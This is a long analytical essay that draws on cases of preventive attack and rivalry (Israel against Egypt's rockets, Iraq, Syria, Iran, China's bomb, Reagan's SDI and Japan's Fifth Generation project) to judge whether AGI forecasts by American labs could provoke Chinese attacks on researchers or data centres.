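Israel and Egypt were still at war, whereas the United States and China are rivals that trade with each other and have not fought since the Korean War. Egypt also had no nuclear weapons to deter Israel. Even so, Israel used covert methods against the rocket programme, though it later bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria. A Chinese government considering attacks on American researchers would have to weigh the risk of conflict with a nuclear power.

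Egypt's rocket program depended on perhaps 20 foreigners, whom it could barely replace. The leading American labs employ thousands of people, and several labs are working on similar models, so losing a few researchers would probably delay AGI very little. Offering researchers better jobs would be much safer for Beijing than attacking them, and many researchers at American labs grew up in China. But Egypt's engineers were much easier to hire away than these researchers would be, because their employer had stopped paying some of them and their rockets did not work.

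## Iraq, Syria, Iran and China: which nuclear programmes were attacked

Israel's campaign against Egypt's rockets might suggest that announcing a weapon invites attack. A fairer comparison also includes attacks that governments considered and rejected, because studying only the programmes that were attacked overlooks governments that spoke just as boldly and came to no harm. Political scientists have collected both kinds of case for nuclear programmes.

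### Attacks made and attacks considered

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. An attack counted if a government authorised it and meant it to delay the target's development of nuclear weapons. A government counted as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never took place, asked another country to join in, or argued for a strike in private; calls for war in newspapers did not count.

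States came close to attacking several other nuclear programmes. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India dropped it at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. In 1994 American officials considered bombing North Korea's facilities before reaching a diplomatic deal.

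Most attacks on nuclear facilities happened during wars that had already begun. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two in peacetime since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They concluded that a state will typically attack another's nuclear facilities only if the two have a history of violent conflict. States were also much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian governments than democracies. Nobody bombed the nuclear facilities of Britain, France, India or Australia, which all built or thought about building a bomb.

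The 2010 study estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict (standard error 1.006), and Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as in Fuhrmann's later work, violent conflict multiplied the odds that a state would target a rival's programme by about 17. Because there are so few cases, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 120. Even with odds 17 times higher, the chance of an attack in any one year is small for most pairs of hostile states.

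The evidence on deterrence is less clear. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in a working-paper version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attacks. Yet in a later survey, Fuhrmann gives the military consequences as one reason the United States did not attack the programmes of China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation as one reason India did not attack Pakistan's. These findings can both be right, since a concern that decides a few cases may not produce a visible pattern across hundreds of pairs of states.

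None of these factors is a public statement. Fuhrmann tested the effect of statements separately five years later.

### Public promises to build a bomb

In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) studied 31 states with a plant that could make the material for a bomb. He paired each state with its neighbours and the major powers for every year from 1945 to 2000. In 13 countries, he found that a leader or cabinet-level official had said unambiguously that the country would get nuclear weapons. He assumed that each statement could influence other governments for five years.

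In the raw figures, states were about twice as likely to face a military dispute after making such a promise. Once Fuhrmann controlled for earlier conflict, military power, distance, trade and other differences, the odds were about a third higher. The plausible range runs from a fifth lower to more than twice as high, so the study does not show that promises provoke disputes, but it does not rule out a large effect either.

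Fuhrmann also tested whether promises made other states more likely to attack a nuclear programme or seriously consider it, and again found no significant effect. This result is much weaker evidence because he had only 40 cases, each a pair of states in a single year, and his first model left out 21 of them. That model's estimate is compatible with a promise cutting the odds by four-fifths or tripling them.

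Leaders also choose when to speak, and those who expect an attack have good reason to keep quiet. The promises on record therefore probably come mostly from leaders who felt safe, which would make promises look less dangerous than they are. American lab executives may also feel safe, since they seldom seem to have foreign attack in mind when they give interviews.

Actual progress towards a bomb seems to matter more. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk of conflict grows as a state gets closer to having nuclear weapons. They attribute this to the commitment problem, much as Fearon and Powell would.

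### Iraq's reactor and Syria's

Iraq bought its Osirak research reactor openly from France, which supplied it for peaceful purposes only. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had placed it under safeguards. Israel was still worried, and in 1977 it asked Iran to join an attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities. Iran declined, but in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor and caused minor damage. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

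A reactor can produce both medical isotopes and plutonium, so Israel had to judge what Iraq intended. The two countries had fought in 1948 and 1973, and Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, made hostile statements about Israel. Fuhrmann counts Iraq among the countries that publicly promised a bomb more than once between 1945 and 2000. These statements probably made Iraq's assurances about the reactor less believable. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said after the raid that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs".

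Syria said nothing about the reactor it was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel discovered it and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel, which had fought several wars with Syria, bombed the reactor itself in September 2007, before it began operating.

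Syria kept its reactor secret, but Israel still bombed it in 2007, and the secrecy may have reduced the diplomatic backlash. Few leaders criticised Israel, whereas after its 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, the head of the IAEA called that raid an attack on the agency's safeguards as well as on Iraq. Syria bulldozed what was left of its site, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more, so it was in a poor position to complain.

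### Iran's announcement and the long delay

In 1974 the Shah said that Iran would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think". This was the boldest Iranian statement about nuclear weapons, and it came decades before anyone bombed Iran to prevent it from getting them. The remark worried foreign governments, but the Shah was an American ally and on good terms with Israel, which proposed the joint attack on Iraq to his government in 1977.

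In April 2006, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had enriched uranium to the level that power stations use. Rival governments already knew about the programme, because an exiled opposition group had revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002 and international inspectors had been visiting it. Iran insisted that the programme was peaceful. In 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 but was still enriching uranium, which it could later use for a bomb.

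Iran's enemies first attacked its nuclear programme covertly. A computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists over the following decade.

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an open attack on Iran's programme less likely than the news media implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and an attack was unlikely to work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites and had the experts to rebuild what it lost. It might also have had hidden sites, as it had kept an enrichment plant near Qom secret until 2009.

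Thirteen years later, on 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, the once secret plant near Qom. Israel and Iran had already begun fighting each other directly. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, described a particularly dangerous cycle of attack and counter-attack in October 2024. Iran had also been enriching uranium to 60 percent, far beyond what power stations need.

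The 2012 assessment was therefore too reassuring, but the 2025 attack fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's main finding about violent conflict. It fits their argument about vulnerability less well, because Iran's programme was still spread out when its enemies bombed it. The 2006 announcement explains little about the timing, because the open strikes came 19 years later. The United States and Israel fought Iran again in 2026, and Iranian forces also struck data centres.

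### China's programme, which the United States left alone

China had many of the features that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attack. It was authoritarian, had fought the United States in Korea, and had faced it in two crises over Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously American officials considered using force.

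The Chinese government authorised a full nuclear weapons effort in 1955 and kept it secret. It did not announce its research institutes or hold opening ceremonies for its plants, and even within the programme it gave them names such as Plant 404. President Kennedy was still alarmed. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be ready to act.

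That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, listed many options, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks and the use of a small nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, considered open force unrealistic. He warned of retaliation and escalation, and thought the risk would be much lower if the Soviet Union cooperated.

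Kennedy therefore tried to interest the Soviet Union, whose relations with China were breaking down. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow raised the subject with Khrushchev, who replied that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Khrushchev, who had himself boasted for years of missiles he did not have, said that whenever someone lacked such weapons, "he was the one who shouted the loudest".

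Taiwan was more willing, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked him whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far inland as Baotou, in northern China, without losing the planes. The CIA studied the idea into 1964, and the Joint Chiefs prepared a plan for air attacks that required many flights.

American intelligence analysts could not reliably identify what to attack. They assumed the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' first bombs had, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready, but it produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou in the spring of 1964 would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

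Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against attacking. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not retaliate against American territory. In an April 1964 study he added that the United States might not have found all the targets, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He also expected the Chinese to rebuild underground with better air defences. In the terms of the earlier calculation, Johnson thought that L was small, the chance of success was low and K was high.

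On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone, but they remained willing to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was also weeks from an election, running as the peace candidate. China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the debris contained uranium instead of plutonium.

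One Chinese statement did help an American analyst predict the test. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, had reportedly told Mali's leader in private that it would take place in October, and agents passed this to Washington. In August, satellite photographs showed a tower at the test site. The CIA still expected no test before the end of the year because it thought China lacked the plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, correctly concluded that a test was close, since the photographs already suggested one and Zhou's remark supplied a date.

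American officials also worried about publicity because they expected a Chinese test to impress neighbouring countries. In 1962 they approved a propaganda campaign to suggest that China was behind schedule. One official proposed helping India to test a bomb first, but the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, rejected this because it would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. On 29 September 1964 the State Department announced that a test might come soon, partly to reduce the test's effect, so the United States said more in public about China's programme than China did.

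| Programme | What its government had said | What rivals could see | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, to 1981 | That the reactor was peaceful, alongside hostile statements about Israel | A French reactor under international safeguards | Iran bombed it in 1980, and Israel destroyed it in 1981 |
| Syria, to 2007 | Nothing | An unfinished reactor built with North Korean help | Israel destroyed it |
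| Iran, from 2006 | That it had enriched uranium for peaceful use | Several plants, one of them secret until 2009 | Sabotage and killings, strikes in June 2025, more fighting in 2026 |
| China, to 1964 | Almost nothing about its facilities | Photographs of plants and a test site, which analysts partly misread | The United States studied an attack and rejected it |

### Whether the strikes worked

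Supporters of preventive attack usually point to Iraq and Syria, neither of which got a bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, says the raids completely destroyed both reactors and set back both programmes for longer than technical problems would have. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that the raid on Iraq had an indirect benefit, because France refused to help the Iraqi nuclear programme after 1981.

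Others doubt that Iraq's Osirak reactor was much of a threat. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter used evidence from Iraqi scientists to question whether Israel's raid substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium.

The raid may also have made Iraq more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

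Braut-Hegghammer's account is consistent with the view that the raid closed Iraq's plutonium route. But Israel may still have faced a greater danger ten years later, because Iraq was now trying harder and hiding its work. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others because Iraq had hidden their existence or location. The war and the inspections that followed did much to stop Iraq's programme, so its failure to get a bomb is weak evidence that the 1981 raid succeeded.

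Syria is a better case for supporters, since no comparable effort is known to have followed the raid. But both countries had a single crucial plant, and INSS accepts that Israel's enemies have since learned to present harder targets. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) argues more generally that coercion sometimes persuades a state to give up its programme but often increases the danger, and that lasting promises of cooperation work better.

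Days after Israel's first strikes in June 2025, Chellaney (2025) wrote in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the strikes might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. It is too early to know whether they will, but the return to war in 2026 shows that they did not settle the conflict.

### What publicity added

Governments' public statements do not account for which of these four programmes rivals attacked. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had never mentioned, and nearly two decades passed between Iran's announcement and the open strikes. Hostility between the states explains more. The Shah's promise of a bomb in 1974 was far more alarming than Ahmadinejad's announcement about fuel for power stations, but neither Israel nor the United States regarded Iran as an enemy at the time.

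The Chinese case shows that hostility was not enough to prompt an attack either. American officials also weighed how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, whether they could find the right plants and how China might retaliate. Statements played a smaller role by helping rivals interpret physical evidence. Whiting used Zhou's remark this way, and Israel may have used Saddam's threats to judge what his reactor was for.

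Data centres, like reactors, are hard to judge by appearance, because the same building can serve customers or train a system with military uses. A Chinese official who sees a huge data centre in a photograph may use the company's forecasts to judge what it is for and how long China has to act.

But a lab's forecast should be less credible to rival states than a leader's promise to build a bomb. Fuhrmann points out that such a promise invites sanctions or even attack, so a leader who does not mean it has good reason not to make it. An executive who predicts AGI, by contrast, attracts investment. If leaders' promises had no detectable effect on military disputes despite those risks, AGI forecasts are unlikely to have a large effect by themselves.

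A military clash over Taiwan would probably endanger American data centres more than any chief executive's public AGI forecast. Attacks on nuclear programmes usually followed recent violence between the two states involved, and a clash would give the United States and China that history. China might then judge the same forecasts much more harshly.

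## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983: a promised advantage over a nuclear rival

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles before they reached the United States. Nobody had built such a defence, and many scientists doubted that anyone could. If it worked, the Soviet Union might lose its ability to deter an American nuclear attack. This is the closest historical parallel to a forecast of superintelligence, because the leader of a rival state was announcing an advantage that was still years away. The Soviet government accused the United States of preparing to strike first, expanded its own research and tried to limit the project by treaty, but it did not attack.

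### Why a shield can threaten a rival

Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to strike back after a surprise attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has 1,000 warheads and that the United States builds a defence able to stop 200. If the Soviet Union attacks first with all 1,000, 800 get through. If the United States attacks first and destroys 850 Soviet warheads on the ground, the defence can stop all 150 that remain for retaliation. A defence too weak to protect a country from a full attack could still make it safer for that country to strike first.

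Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) quotes an American intelligence estimate in which analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet defences. They thought Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened American retaliation.

Soviet leaders could also fear American superiority without expecting a war. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told East Germany's security chief that the United States was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war", a remark quoted in Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Fearon's declining state likewise fears the peace it will have to accept as it weakens.

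The two governments had dealt with the problem in 1972 by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences. Reagan's speech put the treaty in doubt.

### What Reagan proposed and what physicists found

Most of Reagan's 1983 speech, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, was about other defence matters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), he hoped the new system would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In the speech, he accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted something better. He warned that the work might not be finished by the end of the century. The government formally established the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, in January 1984.

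The most futuristic part of the plan was directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams that could hit a missile thousands of kilometres away. The American Physical Society, an association of physicists, asked a group that included scientists from military and weapons laboratories to assess them. In April 1987 the group, including Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, reported in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* that "even in the best of circumstances" scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to judge whether such weapons could work.

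The best chemical lasers produced a little over 200 kilowatts and needed to be at least 100 times as powerful. Another type, the excimer laser, produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules, but the group calculated that a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. Nobody had shown that an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion could be militarily useful. The system would also have to track missiles, tell warheads from decoys and survive attacks on its own satellites. The group thought that defeating the weapons might be easier and cheaper for the Soviet Union than building them would be for the United States.

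Supporters of SDI objected. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, the Heritage Foundation pointed out that the group had studied only directed-energy weapons, although SDI also included interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them, and said that the group had not justified its estimate of a decade. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued for a more optimistic view in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987). The physicists' caution proved justified. By the end of the century, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

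Reagan, meanwhile, had become more confident. In October 1986 he told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the United States was making such progress that it would not need ten years, and that he could not have said so a few years earlier. He was giving a timeline directly to the rival it concerned. Six months later, the physicists reported that nobody yet knew whether the main weapons were possible.

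### Andropov's reply and the war scare

Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, answered Reagan's speech within four days in the newspaper *Pravda*. He said the United States wanted a missile defence so that it could strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. He also accused Reagan of lying about Soviet missile deployments in Europe. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, American diplomats described his tone as the sharpest from the top Soviet leader for some time. They attributed it partly to the missile defence plan and partly to other quarrels, including Reagan's earlier speech calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

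That November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The KGB had been running a project called RYaN since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and during the exercise the Soviet military put some of its nuclear forces on alert. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war.

The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concluded that the Soviet war scare was real. An American intelligence advisory board had gone further in 1990, saying that the United States might have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive published the board's report with *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). The National Security Archive (2018) later published Soviet documents that, in its view, confirm that senior intelligence, military and political figures feared a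 Western first strike to varying degrees. One is a 1981 speech in which Andropov told the KGB not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack.

Miles disagrees. He argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was hiding an attack and never considered striking first. By his account, RYaN was still a small research and development project in 1983 and could not have issued a warning. That June, after Reagan's speech, Andropov told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war "could happen through miscalculation".

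There is good evidence that some Soviet forces were on alert, but much weaker evidence that the leadership expected an attack. Some Soviet records are still secret, and Andropov may have had unrecorded conversations in hospital. A frightened officer could have started a war that the leadership did not want.

SDI was at most a minor cause of the 1983 war scare. RYaN, the Soviet intelligence operation to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, began two years before Reagan's speech. The United States was also about to deploy missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, while SDI could not yet stop any warheads. A Soviet strike during NATO's Able Archer exercise would have been a pre-emptive response to an attack that seemed imminent, not a preventive strike against a shield that might exist in 2000.

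### The Soviet defence industry takes its chance

Podvig reconstructs what happened inside the Soviet government mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. Soviet leaders publicly denounced the plan at once but did little about it in private. The commission that supervised military industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, but Podvig could not link anything it discussed to Reagan's initiative.

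The commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industrialists under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet engineers had spent much of the 1970s on a programme to destroy warheads with lasers, which the government closed in 1978 after it failed. They could therefore judge Reagan's forecast for themselves.

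American weapons tests prompted a quicker Soviet response than the speech had. In 1984 the United States twice tested a rocket for destroying satellites, launched from a fighter aircraft. The rocket was not part of SDI. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon called Kontakt.

The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic about SDI than the generals or politicians were, because it could use the American plan to ask for money. In July 1985 the government approved two huge research programmes, D-20 and SK-1000. They were meant to have the technology for a layered missile defence ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, with no commitment to deploy it. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The industry even included the Mir space station in SK-1000, probably to secure the station's funding. The American services had similarly used Khrushchev's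 missile claims to ask for money.

| Approved | Soviet programme | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | D-20 | Ground-based missile defences, above all around Moscow | The Moscow system began trial service in 1989, and work on its successors slowed |
| July 1985 | SK-1000 | Space-based defences and weapons against satellites | A test craft failed to reach orbit in 1987, and work on beam weapons seems to have stopped |
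| 1987 | Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | Helping Soviet missiles survive and get past a defence | A contingency plan that the government never carried out |
| 1987 | Kontseptsiya-R | Destroying the satellites of an American defence | One improved interceptor was in service from 1991 to 1993 |

Soviet priorities for the test craft, Skif-DM, changed quickly. The craft grew out of a 1976 plan for an anti-satellite laser, but by 1984 the engineers still had no suitable laser. In 1985 the government ordered them to fly a mock-up as soon as possible. By February 1987 Soviet leaders were trying to negotiate limits on space weapons, so officials cancelled the onboard experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the May launch only at the last moment. A software error then stopped the craft from reaching orbit, which Podvig thinks probably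 spared the Soviet Union a diplomatic setback.

### Reykjavik and the cheaper answer

Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Gorbachev proposed to halve both sides' long-range nuclear weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would observe the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep work on space-based defences inside laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reported that Reagan was willing to keep the treaty for ten years but insisted on being free to develop and test defences outside the laboratory. The talks failed over this point, and Gorbachev withdrew his concessions.

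Gorbachev nevertheless told Reagan that SDI was "not of military concern" to the Soviet Union, which would respond differently and more cheaply. He had an obvious reason to sound unworried, and his government was not yet fully prepared. On 14 October, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the armed forces and industry for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. The plans reached the Defence Council in July 1987.

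Soviet engineers proposed missile engines that would burn for less time, because a missile is easiest to find and destroy while its engines are burning and all its warheads are still together. They also considered rotating the missile so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. A more ambitious plan would have given the heaviest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that one launch presented the defence with eight targets early in the flight. The designers expected no significant loss of payload. Attacking the satellites was cheaper still. By Soviet estimates, Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000, although Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are unreliable.

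In 1987 the Soviet Union stopped making limits on SDI a condition of disarmament and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. American officials claimed after Reykjavik that SDI had brought Moscow back to negotiations, and some historians believe that it helped end the Cold War by showing Soviet leaders that they could not compete. Podvig argues that SDI made agreement harder. When the Soviet Union agreed in November 1984 to resume talks, it had not significantly changed its positions since 1983, and its officials did not closely study SDI's effect on their forces until about 1985. He finds no sign that the Soviet response to SDI put substantial extra strain on the economy, because few of the projects were new. His evidence comes largely from one official's papers, but on timing it is better than the American claims, which came from people defending the programme.

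### The offer to share

At Reykjavik, Reagan answered the charge that he wanted to strike first by offering to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence once both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), an American account of the meeting, also records him saying that only the United States had nuclear weapons after the Second World War. He said it could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to put the weapons under international control.

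Gorbachev did not believe the offer. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a printed version of the same record, he said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so giving away its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would abandon the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

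Reagan may well have been sincere, but that did not solve the commitment problem. He would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could build the system, and a later president would decide whether to honour the promise. Sharing the designs would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the system, giving American generals a strong reason to object.

Gorbachev's proposed limit on testing would have reassured Moscow more than Reagan's promise to share the technology did, because it would have restricted what the United States could build. Reagan rejected the limit because he thought it would stop the project. A lab that promises to share the benefits of AGI, but accepts no limit on what it builds, gives Beijing a similar reason for doubt.

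### Why the Soviet Union did not attack

Podvig describes no Soviet plan to attack the laboratories or companies working on SDI. The papers he used are mainly about weapons programmes, so they might not mention such a plan, but no other evidence suggests that one existed.

American nuclear weapons are enough to explain why the Soviet Union did not attack openly. The United States could have destroyed it in return, so Moscow's losses from acting (K in the earlier calculation) would have exceeded anything it could hope to save. An attack would have started the catastrophe that Moscow feared SDI might one day make possible. But fear of retaliation does not fully explain why there was no covert sabotage, since Moscow might have hoped to deny it.

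The experts' timetable helps explain that. Velikhov's commission gave Soviet leaders a reason to think they had until about 2000, so b, the probability that the rival was close to a decisive advantage, was very low. Waiting was also fairly safe, because the United States would have had to test weapons in space and then put many of them into orbit, and the Soviets could have followed this on radar. A company that forecasts superintelligence in two years leaves a rival much less time, and it can do most of the work inside buildings, where it is harder to observe.

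Countermeasures reduced L, the loss that an American success would cause the Soviet Union. If they preserved nine-tenths of what it stood to lose, L in the earlier illustration would fall from 100 to 10, and covert sabotage with a 30 percent chance of success would no longer be worthwhile even if an American breakthrough were certain. But Soviet leaders gained real confidence in countermeasures only in 1986 and 1987. Before then, nuclear deterrence and the distant date of any breakthrough must have mattered more.

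Like the Soviet Union, China has nuclear weapons to protect it from a stronger United States, and Fearon expects them to still deter attacks after AGI. But China would find it harder than the Soviet Union did to plan a cheap technical countermeasure. Soviet engineers knew that any American shield would have to find and hit missiles in flight, so they could design missiles that were harder to find and hit. Chinese engineers cannot design countermeasures to superintelligence until they know which weapons or methods it would give the United States.

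## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981: an AI forecast and rival programmes

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan to build computers with something like human intelligence. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started computing programmes, and supporters cited Japan as a reason for them. These governments were responding to a forecast about AI itself, but only by competing. The official who did most to promote the American programme used the Japanese plan to raise money, although he did not think it posed a major threat.

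### What Japan announced

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in a leading computing journal, the project was to run alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The first four generations of computers had used, in turn, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips that held a whole processor. In the keynote speech, printed in Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the planners called the next machines "knowledge information processing systems". These would store knowledge about a subject and draw conclusions from it, instead of mainly doing arithmetic.

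The project had a distant deadline. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) described the goal as innovative computer systems "for the 1990s". In 1982 the government and private companies founded ICOT, a research institute in Tokyo, to do the work.

Foreigners disagreed about Japan's motives. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the computer scientist John McCarthy interpreted the project as an attempt to stop copying and make original discoveries. He thought many people, including many Japanese, believed the country had relied too much on imported science. Robert Cooper, director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought Japan mainly wanted computers that could translate between Japanese and other languages.

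### A bet on logic

The Japanese engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Ann is Carl's grandmother. With thousands of rules, it may have to try many of them before it finds a chain that leads to an answer. The engineers hoped to speed up this search with parallel machines, in which many processors work at once.

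When several rules fit a problem, an ordinary logic program tries one, then backs up and tries the next if it fails. A program on the Japanese machines could test the opening conditions of all these rules at once, but it then committed to one and dropped the others. This made the work easier to divide among processors, but the computer no longer searched every possibility automatically, so programmers had to write more of the search themselves.

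By 1992 ICOT had working machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, lists five models of ICOT's "parallel inference machine", including one with 512 processors. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts total investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The machines were fast at logical deduction, but they did not have human intelligence and they failed commercially. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few companies wanted special computers that required an unfamiliar kind of programming. The original forecast was wrong about what the machines could do, though the engineers built the kind of hardware they had planned.

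### Washington finds a reason to spend

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, traces the initiative to Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office. Kahn had wanted more money since taking over in 1979, two years before the Tokyo conference. DARPA had cut basic research on computing in the mid-1970s, and he believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. He brought the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan.

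Kahn's justification for the programme changed between drafts. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and that they had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the May 1983 draft, Kahn named the Soviet Union as the rival instead of Japan, but he still described the programme as "a fifth generation activity".

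The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, followed in October 1983. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million and justified the spending by the need to hold off larger enemy forces with smarter weapons. It proposed three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. An appendix mentions related programmes "within the United States and abroad" without naming any. The three main research areas (chips, computer design and AI) had stayed the same throughout.

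Cooper continued to invoke Japan when he talked to Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told him that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and recommended substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and, according to Roland and Shiman, had concluded that the Japanese were far behind in computers and AI and were taking the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had made the trip specifically to collect material for this argument. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

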